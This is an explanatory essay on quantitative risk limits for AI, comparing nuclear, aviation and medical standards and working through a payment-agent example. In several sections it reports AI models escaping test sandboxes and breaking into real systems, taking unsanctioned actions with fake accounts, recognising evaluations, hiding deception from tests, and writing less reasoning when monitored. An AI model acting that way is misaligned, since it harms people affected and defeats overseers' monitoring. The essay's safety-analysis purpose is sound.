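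In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supposes that people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year. He reasons that the acceptable chance of extinction would then be one in 100 million to one in a billion, which makes current AI "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". These figures imply a present risk of about one in 1,000 a year, or roughly 10% a century.

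Russell's starting figure is much stricter than real reactor limits. The US working limit on core damage is one in 10,000 reactor-years, and it is unclear from the accident record whether reactors meet even that. Koch, a columnist for *The New World*, reports another version of the comparison in which Russell used one in a million. Using the US limit would change the ratio, but a 10% chance of extinction would still be intolerable by any of these standards.

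Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a reactor, but that a 10% estimate inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Some people in AI companies would say this of their own estimates. Even so, a reactor operator who could not rule out a 10% chance of disaster would not get a licence. Russell wants the same burden of proof for AI, and told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

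The comparison with medicine is less one-sided, since the FDA would probably approve an implant whose surgery killed 1% of patients. But those patients are already ill and choose to have the operation. NASA's astronauts also volunteer, whereas most people killed in an AI catastrophe would have had no say in whether to take the risk.

Other recent proposals copy the industries' methods instead of their numerical targets. David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories need layers of redundant safeguards so that one human error cannot lead to disaster, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, recommends self-regulation on the nuclear model because if one AI firm is reckless, others may feel they have to follow. Within a year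 of the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies founded a body to inspect one another's plants.

### A budget for each action

Suppose AI agents around the world take 10 billion actions a day, as they would if a billion people each set off ten. If each action had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be ten catastrophes a day. To expect only one in 1,000 years, the probability per action would have to be

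1 / (10¹⁰ × 365 × 1,000) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶

This assumes that any action could cause a catastrophe if it went wrong, and that nothing else would prevent it. In practice, most actions are harmless, such as looking up a train time, and other barriers may stop a dangerous one. Let N be the number of actions a day, D the number of days per permitted catastrophe, f the share of actions that could be catastrophic, and b the share of failures that get past the barriers. The permitted failure probability at each dangerous opportunity is then

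p = 1 / (N × D × f × b)

If one action in a million is dangerous and the barriers stop 99% of failures, p is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, which is 100 million times as high as before. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Permitted failure probability per dangerous opportunity |
| --- | --- |
| none | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| a trillion actions a day | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| one action in 10,000 is dangerous | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
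| one action in a billion is dangerous | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| barriers stop 90% of failures | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| barriers stop 99.99% of failures | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| one catastrophe per million years | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

AI companies could count the actions from their logs, but the share that is dangerous and the strength of the barriers are guesses.

The chosen target of one catastrophe in 1,000 years is lax for the worst outcomes. If the catastrophe were extinction, the target would allow nearly a 10% chance of it each century. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that regulators' limits for an accident killing 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Even the loosest of these is 1,000 times stricter than this target, although such limits often apply to a single site or activity.

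The permitted figure of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ is a probability of failure on demand. British nuclear inspectors accept no claim below 10⁻⁴ for a single computer-based system. If 10⁻⁴ were the lowest probability anyone could demonstrate for the AI, the barriers could let through only about three in every 10,000 of its failures. Two barriers could achieve that if they failed independently and each missed about one failure in 60.

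If the AI had 10,000 dangerous opportunities a day, confirming a failure rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per opportunity by the rule of three would take 30 years without a failure. Near misses, where the barriers stop a failure, could show sooner that the rate is too high. At the permitted rate, the AI would fail about once in ten years, and the barriers would stop 99 of every 100 failures. Two or three near misses in one year would be strong evidence that the AI was exceeding the permitted rate.

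### When failures share a cause

The calculation assumes the barriers work equally well against every failure. Suppose the main barrier is a second model that checks the first, and 5% of dangerous failures come from a blind spot that both models share. The second model then misses about 6% of failures instead of 1%, and the expected time between catastrophes falls from 1,000 years to about 170. Even if the second model caught every other failure, the expected time would rise only to 200 years.

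Copies of one model also share its flaws. Suppose a developer releases a new model every year, and each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that will cause a catastrophe while the model is in use. The expected rate is then at least one catastrophe per 100 years. To keep the rate to one per 1,000 years, the developer would have to be 99.9% sure that each new model had no such flaw. Billions of harmless actions might not provide that confidence if the flaw appears only in rare conditions. Vance feared that commercial pressure would produce AI that was almost always safe but failed catastrophically in conditions no one had anticipated.

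The engineer in MIRI's series worries that training may make such flaws harder to find. A flat tyre on a moving car is an evident failure, while a flat spare is a hidden one. Developers sometimes test a model by giving it an apparent opportunity to deceive them. If they then train it to pass those tests, it may learn to be honest, or it may learn to recognise tests and hide its deception, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

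A deliberate attacker would also raise f and b above their averages in ordinary use, by creating dangerous opportunities and looking for a way past the barriers.

### Rules that are easier to keep than tasks are to finish

An agent that fails at one task in ten does not necessarily break safety rules that often. When Vance worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, the system could speak only sentences that people had approved in advance, so it could not make up an insult, however badly it misheard an order.

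An AI may be able to keep a rule just by doing nothing, even if finishing a task would take a hundred correct steps. One of Vance's readers argued that a network for reading handwritten digits could cut its error rate to between one in a million and one in ten million by answering "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2% of digits. Another reader doubted that this would work for complicated tasks without a lot of engineering for each one.

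Rules are easiest to keep when ordinary software can enforce them. If a bank's computer rejects every transfer above $1,000, an AI agent cannot send $1 million in one payment, whatever it decides. Engineers can test the few lines of code that check the amount, or prove them correct. The agent could still send 1,000 payments of $1,000, so the bank would also need a daily limit on the total.

This approach works less well for a rule such as "never help anyone make a biological weapon". No simple program can recognise every form of help, and a model that refused all questions about biology would be useless to doctors.

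Even a simple barrier can fail if someone sets it up wrongly. Robinson wrote after a series of incidents in which agents had left their controlled test environments and attacked outside systems. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that in four such cases a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet.

### Proposals for numeric limits

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, compare three kinds of limit:

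| Limit on | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| computing power used in training | 10²⁵ operations, above which EU law imposes extra duties | only loosely related to danger |
| capability | the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus | ignores how likely anyone is to use it that way |
| risk | the yearly chance of a given harm may rise by at most a set amount | very hard to estimate |

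Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies choose a risk limit, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, and then base most decisions on those capabilities, which they can test.

Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 0.01 percentage points a year to the chance of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. If 20 groups a year attempt such an attack, the model may raise each group's chance of success by about five in a million. If 200 groups do, the limit for each is ten times smaller. The company must then judge how much biological skill in a model would help a group by that amount, but no practical experiment could detect such a small effect. Governments also know more than companies about how many groups are trying.

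Because the estimates are so weak, Koessler and colleagues want the limits to inform decisions without settling them. A company that exceeded one might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run further tests. The NRC uses its nuclear safety goals in much the same way.

A limit also needs a clear scope. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The FAA replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the old total of 90. If an AI company set a separate limit for each of 50 harms and never added them up, it could accept a large total risk without noticing.

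The baseline is harder to choose. For an existing danger such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would limit how much a model increases the risk. But if each company measures that increase from the risk that its competitors' models already pose, all of them can be reckless, since each can say that its model adds little.

A later proposal by Campos and colleagues (2025) would pair each level of capability with a measurable level of protection. For example, once a model reaches a certain level of skill in biology, jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards) might have to succeed less than 1% of the time. A company that could not achieve that would pause.

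### What company frameworks and laws require

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. No company stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity, and none set a numeric standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum jailbreak rate. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped develop the criteria, and they scored written commitments, not what the companies do.

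Some companies put numbers on the harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not give an acceptable probability for such harm. xAI sets its threshold for some kinds of attack at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind has no explicit criteria for accepting risks from misalignment, because it considers its thresholds for those risks exploratory.

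The European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, does not set a numerical limit on risk. A company that signs it must define measurable levels of risk in terms of capabilities, add a safety margin, and proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. The company may estimate probability as a percentage or simply as "unlikely". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk but must do so in advance, so they cannot relax it when they want to release a model.

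California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and lets the state fine them up to $1 million each time they break their own rules. This gives companies a reason to write vague rules, which are harder to break.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US federal proposals that would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards. It could also set a limit, possibly numeric, on how fast capabilities grow, but this would not limit the probability of a disaster.

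A safety threshold has to specify how likely a harm must be as well as how severe, as a draft bill from Anthropic shows. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model that posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Nearly any capable model poses some risk of this kind, so officials would still have to decide how likely the harm must be. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic agreed to revise it.

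### Are numeric limits worth having?

Every company that releases a model accepts some risk, whether or not it states a figure. The engineer in MIRI's series complains that no major laboratory has published an estimate of the risk that remains after its safeguards. A published limit would let outsiders question the company's choice and notice if it later weakened the limit. It would also let the company compare dangers and spend more on its biological safeguards if, for example, they left ten times as much expected harm as its cyber safeguards.

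The main objection is that there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Published guesses about the chance that AI destroys civilisation vary so widely that a company could pass almost any test by choosing its experts. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

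Engineers answer that risk assessors often need only the right power of ten. If the limit is three in a million, a risk of 5% and a risk of 10% are both far too high. This is a good answer to company leaders who themselves put the risk at 10% or more. But if the limit were an added 0.01 percentage points in the chance of a biological attack, it would lie well within the experts' uncertainty, so the answer doesn't help decide whether a model adds 0.005 or 0.02 points.

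A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a biological attack into five stages, from the idea to the release, and asking different experts about each. An expert who sees only one stage is less able to steer the combined estimate. But small biases multiply, so if all five experts guess half the true probability, the combined estimate is 32 times too low.

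The case is strongest for limits on things that someone can count, such as how often a jailbreak succeeds or a barrier stops a dangerous action. Government evaluators inside AI companies could check those figures without agreeing on the probability of extinction. A limit on the total risk would still help in deciding how strict these specific limits should be, but a company should not be able to release a model just because its own estimate of the total risk falls below that limit.

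## What the cases share, and whether a probability per action fits systems that change

The table below gives each figure in its own unit. The "best figure" is the lowest rate that someone has measured or that a regulator will accept.

| System | Unit | Target | Best figure | How people show it | Safe state | What limits the damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airliner systems | flight hour | 10⁻⁹ for each catastrophic failure condition | calculated only; about 10⁻⁷ for fatal accidents from all causes | fault trees, design rules | none in flight | backups |
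| Reactor core | reactor-year | 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ in the world record | risk assessment | partial: it shuts down but still needs cooling | containment, evacuation |
| Reactor protection computer | demand | depends on the plant | 10⁻⁴ | software analysis, statistical tests | shutdown | second system without software |
| IDx-DR eye test | patient with the disease | at most 15% missed | 13% missed | clinical trial | referral to a specialist | later tests |
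| Sign detector on a taxiing aircraft | sign | 2 × 10⁻⁴ overlooked | requirement only | calculation, then tests | stopping | pilots who also look |
| Waymo cars | mile | fewer crashes than human drivers | 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 | crash records | stopping, usually | several kinds of sensor, low speed |
| Language models | question | none | 2.2% wrong on *Humanity's First Exam* | benchmarks | refusing | human review |
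| AI agents | task | none | 54% of OpenAI's two- to four-hour research tasks not completed | company records | stopping to ask, sometimes | permissions, human review |
| Redwood's story filter | sentence | no injuries at all | 0.003% | labelled samples | writing another sentence | the output is only a story |
| AI that could cause a catastrophe | none agreed | none adopted | no record | capability tests, company policies | not always | safeguards, limited access |

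Only a few of these units can be soundly converted to hours. Reactor-years can, because a reactor runs for most of the year. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Waymo's cars have about two injury crashes per 100,000 hours. Missed cases of eye disease have no natural hourly rate. Even when two rates are both hourly, they may cover very different harms, such as a broken wrist and the loss of an airliner.

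In most of the cases, a pilot, a second shutdown system or a later test may catch a single failure before it leads to disaster.

In aviation, nuclear power and medicine, the number also applies to a particular design. A company that uses an AI agent, by contrast, may get a new model every few months, and the agent may keep notes that change how it handles the next task.

### What a failure probability needs in order to predict

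Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out what an assessor must settle before estimating how often a language model will fail. The underlying formula is the one Pai uses, which adds up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the system fails. Past tests can predict future failures only under five conditions:

1. The system stays the same.
2. The assessor knows the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in use.
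3. The trials are independent, or the assessor knows how they are related.
4. Someone can recognise a failure.
5. The system behaves the same way in tests and in use.

Zhao's example is a model that answers customers' billing disputes. The company will accept the model only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations contain a serious failure, such as wrong advice or a leak of account details. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the 95% upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence is not strong enough to accept the model. About 1,500 independent conversations with the same share of failures would bring the bound just below 2.5%.

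Real conversations may not be independent. Suppose the 1,500 conversations come in groups of ten, with a single billing error behind each group, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5. They then provide about as much information as 270 independent conversations.

The operational profile matters just as much. Zhao cites a study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, the model would get about 13% wrong. With the proportions reversed, it would get about 41% wrong. The profile also has to cover how people write their requests. Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the format of a prompt could shift the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, by up to 76 percentage points.

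A failure rate can depend heavily on which transcripts are counted, as Anthropic's search for security incidents shows. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, or one per 47,000 transcripts. It later found a fourth, then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, which gives a rate of one per 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because most of the added transcripts gave Claude little opportunity to break into anything.

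Testing more conversations doesn't correct for a judge's errors either. If a judge misses a third of serious failures, the measured rate will be 2% when the true rate is 3%. Zhao notes that language models used as judges can favour longer answers or their own, and that checking whether judges agree cannot detect a bias they share.

### New versions

A company may not know that its system has changed. According to Zhao, the system includes the model's learned values, its standing instructions, the documents it retrieves, its filters and the software that routes each request. A change to any of these can alter the failure rate. Zhao cites Chen and colleagues, who found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

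A newer version can also be better in one respect and worse in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5 did, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse. An average over all three could have hidden the decline.

The FDA's change control plans address this for medical devices by specifying in advance which changes are permitted and how they will be tested. A company that rents a model from another developer may have no such plan and may not learn what changed.

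### Memory within a session

An agent's failure rate can change even if its learned values stay fixed, because earlier messages and mistakes remain in its working memory. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of reasoning or coding tasks in a single conversation (*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, 2026). They then fitted a statistical model in which the conversation moves between hidden states, each with its own success rates.

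For Claude on reasoning tasks and GPT-5.2 on coding tasks, assuming that the system could be in several states predicted later results better than assuming independent outcomes. The researchers suggest that ignoring the dependence between outcomes may make reliability estimates overconfident. They took the task order from benchmarks, so the results may not match a normal working session.

Suppose an agent fails 1% of tasks in 80% of its sessions and 21% of tasks in the other 20%, for an average failure rate of 5%. A tester who runs ten sessions of 20 tasks each has an 11% chance of seeing only sessions with the lower rate and concluding that the agent fails about 1% of the time. If the 200 tasks were independent and each had a 5% chance of failure, an estimate that low would be very unlikely.

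Clearing the memory after each task would make the trials more independent, but the agent would lose information it needs for long jobs. Memory that lasts between sessions can preserve a mistake. If an agent records a fraudulent bank account as genuine, it may pay that account every month.

### Users and attackers who adapt

People change how they use a system as they come to trust it. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of routine invoices and 5% of unusual ones. If only 1% of the invoices staff give it at first are unusual, it fails on about 0.15% of all its invoices. If staff later raise that share to 20%, it fails on about 1.1%, roughly seven times the earlier rate, although its failure rate on each kind of invoice has not changed.

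An assessor can allow for this by keeping a separate failure rate for each situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) proposes for machine-learning components in systems such as driverless cars. When the mix of situations changes, the assessor can recalculate the overall rate without repeating every test, but this works only for situations someone has thought to separate.

Attackers are harder to handle because they choose their inputs after seeing how the system responds. A criminal who finds an invoice layout that fools the agent will keep using it, and the same layout may work on every company whose agent uses the same model. Zhao therefore keeps security separate from reliability and recommends testing against deliberate attacks.

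### Models that recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. Such an evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

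A model can suspect a test and still behave normally. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more direct measure, which is how often awareness of a test affects a model's choices. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal values during automated audits and judged that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

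The effect on a failure estimate could be large. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests but never in real use, and behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure would normally support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000. Here only 120 of those tests show how the model behaves in real use, so they support a limit of one in 40. This is a worst case, and AISI's figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way.

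A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. In the four incidents Anthropic found, the testers had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Such a test could overstate how often the model would attack a system it knew to be real.

The cause of an improvement can be just as hard to establish. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate AISI test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because they were better trained or because they recognised the test.

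Engineers have met this problem before. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests, and on the road some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. European regulators later added tests on ordinary roads. AI developers can also measure failures in real use, but this depends on monitoring, which a model may detect too. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored.

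### An agent that handles payments

Suppose a company's agent pays 100,000 invoices a month and its developer replaces the model every month. The most serious common failure is paying the wrong account.

A month without such a failure supports a limit of about one in 33,000 payments, with 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take 30 months, and the evidence would come from 30 different versions. In general, experience with one version cannot support a limit much below three divided by the number of times that version acts.

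The same constraint applies to the catastrophe allowance of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per dangerous opportunity. With 10,000 opportunities a day, data from a version that lasts 30 days could support an upper limit on the catastrophe rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ per opportunity, about 370 times the allowance.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who helped run the 1986 experiment on separately written programs, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliable parts do not make a safe system. She explains that accidents often happen when parts that all work as specified interact unsafely.

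One example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. Its software probably registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson considers a failure probability for such software misleading, because nothing in it wore out or broke. It worked as its designers had specified, in a situation they had not thought through.

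Leveson's alternative is to look for unsafe control actions. Engineers work out who or what controls each process, then ask when it would be dangerous for an action to be missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or too long or short.

For the payment agent, this could reveal a danger that an invoice test would miss. A criminal posing as a supplier sends the company new bank details. One program updates the supplier's record, the agent pays the invoice, and a fraud check passes the payment because the account matches the record. Each program has worked as specified, but the money has gone to the criminal. Whichever version of the model it uses, the company could prevent this by phoning the supplier, on a number it already has, before the first payment to a changed account.

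Defenders of probabilities can reply that the company should count every payment that reaches the wrong account, whichever program was responsible. The rate would then include failures caused by unsafe interactions. Zhao adds that a probability can describe the assessor's uncertainty about which inputs cause failures.

This is a good answer for frauds common enough to appear in the records. It is weaker for a fraud that has not happened yet, which Leveson's method may identify in advance. But that method does not tell the company whether the remaining risk is small enough, or whether this month's version is worse than last month's. Zhao accepts part of Leveson's point, since a low average failure rate does not by itself establish that a system is safe.

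### Carrying confidence across an update

Littlewood, Strigini and Bishop treat a failure probability as a statement of how much confidence the evidence justifies. ONR likewise generally expects 95% to 99% confidence in any failure probability.

An assessor can still use evidence from before a change if they state why it remains relevant. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor starts 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is at most one in 10,000 driving situations, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The paper's method then assumes the worst case that fits those beliefs.

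After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer situations would. Further winter evidence helps less and less, because the assessor still doubts whether it applies to summer.

In this example, only the season changes, not the car. Salako and Muhammad describe related methods for a system that has changed, but these assume that the change is an improvement. Given the mixed results for Opus 5.5, that assumption would be hard to defend for the payment agent without testing each kind of failure. Even if each update independently had a 90% chance of being no worse than the last, the chance that 12 in a row were no worse would be only 28%.

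Bishop and colleagues also proposed "confidence bootstrapping" for driverless cars, which resembles the gradual introduction of a new aircraft. The company could give each new version 1,000 small payments, then 10,000, then the rest. A version that misdirected one payment in 300 would have a 96% chance of doing so at least once in the first stage, while little money was at stake. This suits monthly updates, but it would not catch a failure that occurs only on large payments.

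### A monitored rate and a stopping rule

*Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, an undated post on the OECD.AI website, suggests that regulators apply two standard tools for machinery to AI. One is the average time to failure, and the other is the "bathtub curve", which describes equipment that fails often when new, then rarely, then often again as it wears out. The curve fits the payment agent poorly because a new version arrives every month and may bring new faults. The post allows for several overlapping curves, but an average over many versions would still be a poor guide to the newest one.

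A monitored rate is less demanding. The company sets a monthly limit, counts the failures and stops the agent if there are too many. Suppose it permits one wrong payment in 10,000, or ten a month, and stops the agent at the 18th wrong payment in a month. A version exactly at the limit would have about a 1.4% chance of a false stop in any month. A version three times as bad would make about one wrong payment a day and be stopped after about 18 days.

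The company needs to find failures quickly, but it doesn't need to predict the failure rate of next month's version. If suppliers take 30 days to complain, the company may stop a later version than the one that caused the problem. Daily checks against bank records would help it find failures sooner.

Monitoring the agent's reasoning could catch some bad payments before they go out, but this may become harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that some of the properties this monitoring depends on were weakening faster than expected. In one AISI test, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models, the figure was about six minutes. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes how monitors can trigger automatic safeguards or human review, but says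 the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

A stopping rule also works only if the company can afford the failures needed to trigger it. A company could accept eighteen misdirected payments of $60 to learn that a version is bad, but not one misdirected payment of $10 million.

### A limit on severity

The company can limit the loss directly. Suppose separate software holds every payment above $5,000 for a person to approve and stops the agent once it has paid out $200,000 in a day. If staff check the accounts every three days and catch all errors, the agent can lose at most $600,000 through payments no one approved before they notice, whatever its failure rate.

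This option depends less on the five conditions than the company's other options do. The limit holds even if the model changes, stores a mistake in memory, is attacked or behaves differently in tests, as long as the agent cannot alter the separate software. Engineers can also keep that software the same when the model changes.

The limit covers only harm that the software can measure, so it would not stop the agent from sending suppliers' bank details to a stranger. A strict limit would also delay legitimate payments on a busy day. To choose a sensible limit, the company still needs a rough idea of how often the agent fails.

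### A safety case

A safety case can combine these kinds of evidence in one written argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this in numbered claims, such as "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", and gives supporting claims for some of them. It lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their capabilities may change suddenly as the models grow.

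Such an argument can change as evidence arrives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents in cybersecurity tests. But outsiders cannot easily check a verbal rating. Without a definition of "low", they cannot tell how many more incidents would justify a higher rating. Several claims in the argument may also depend on the same tests, so a model that recognised those tests could weaken them all.

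For the payment agent, the safety case could rest mainly on the spending limits and the telephone check, because neither depends on the model. The monthly count would cover ordinary mistakes. A failure probability per payment would help the company decide how quickly to expand use of a new version, but it should apply only to that version and to the kinds of invoice it has handled. The company would have to review the case before each update, or sooner if the agent gained a new power, such as changing suppliers' bank details.
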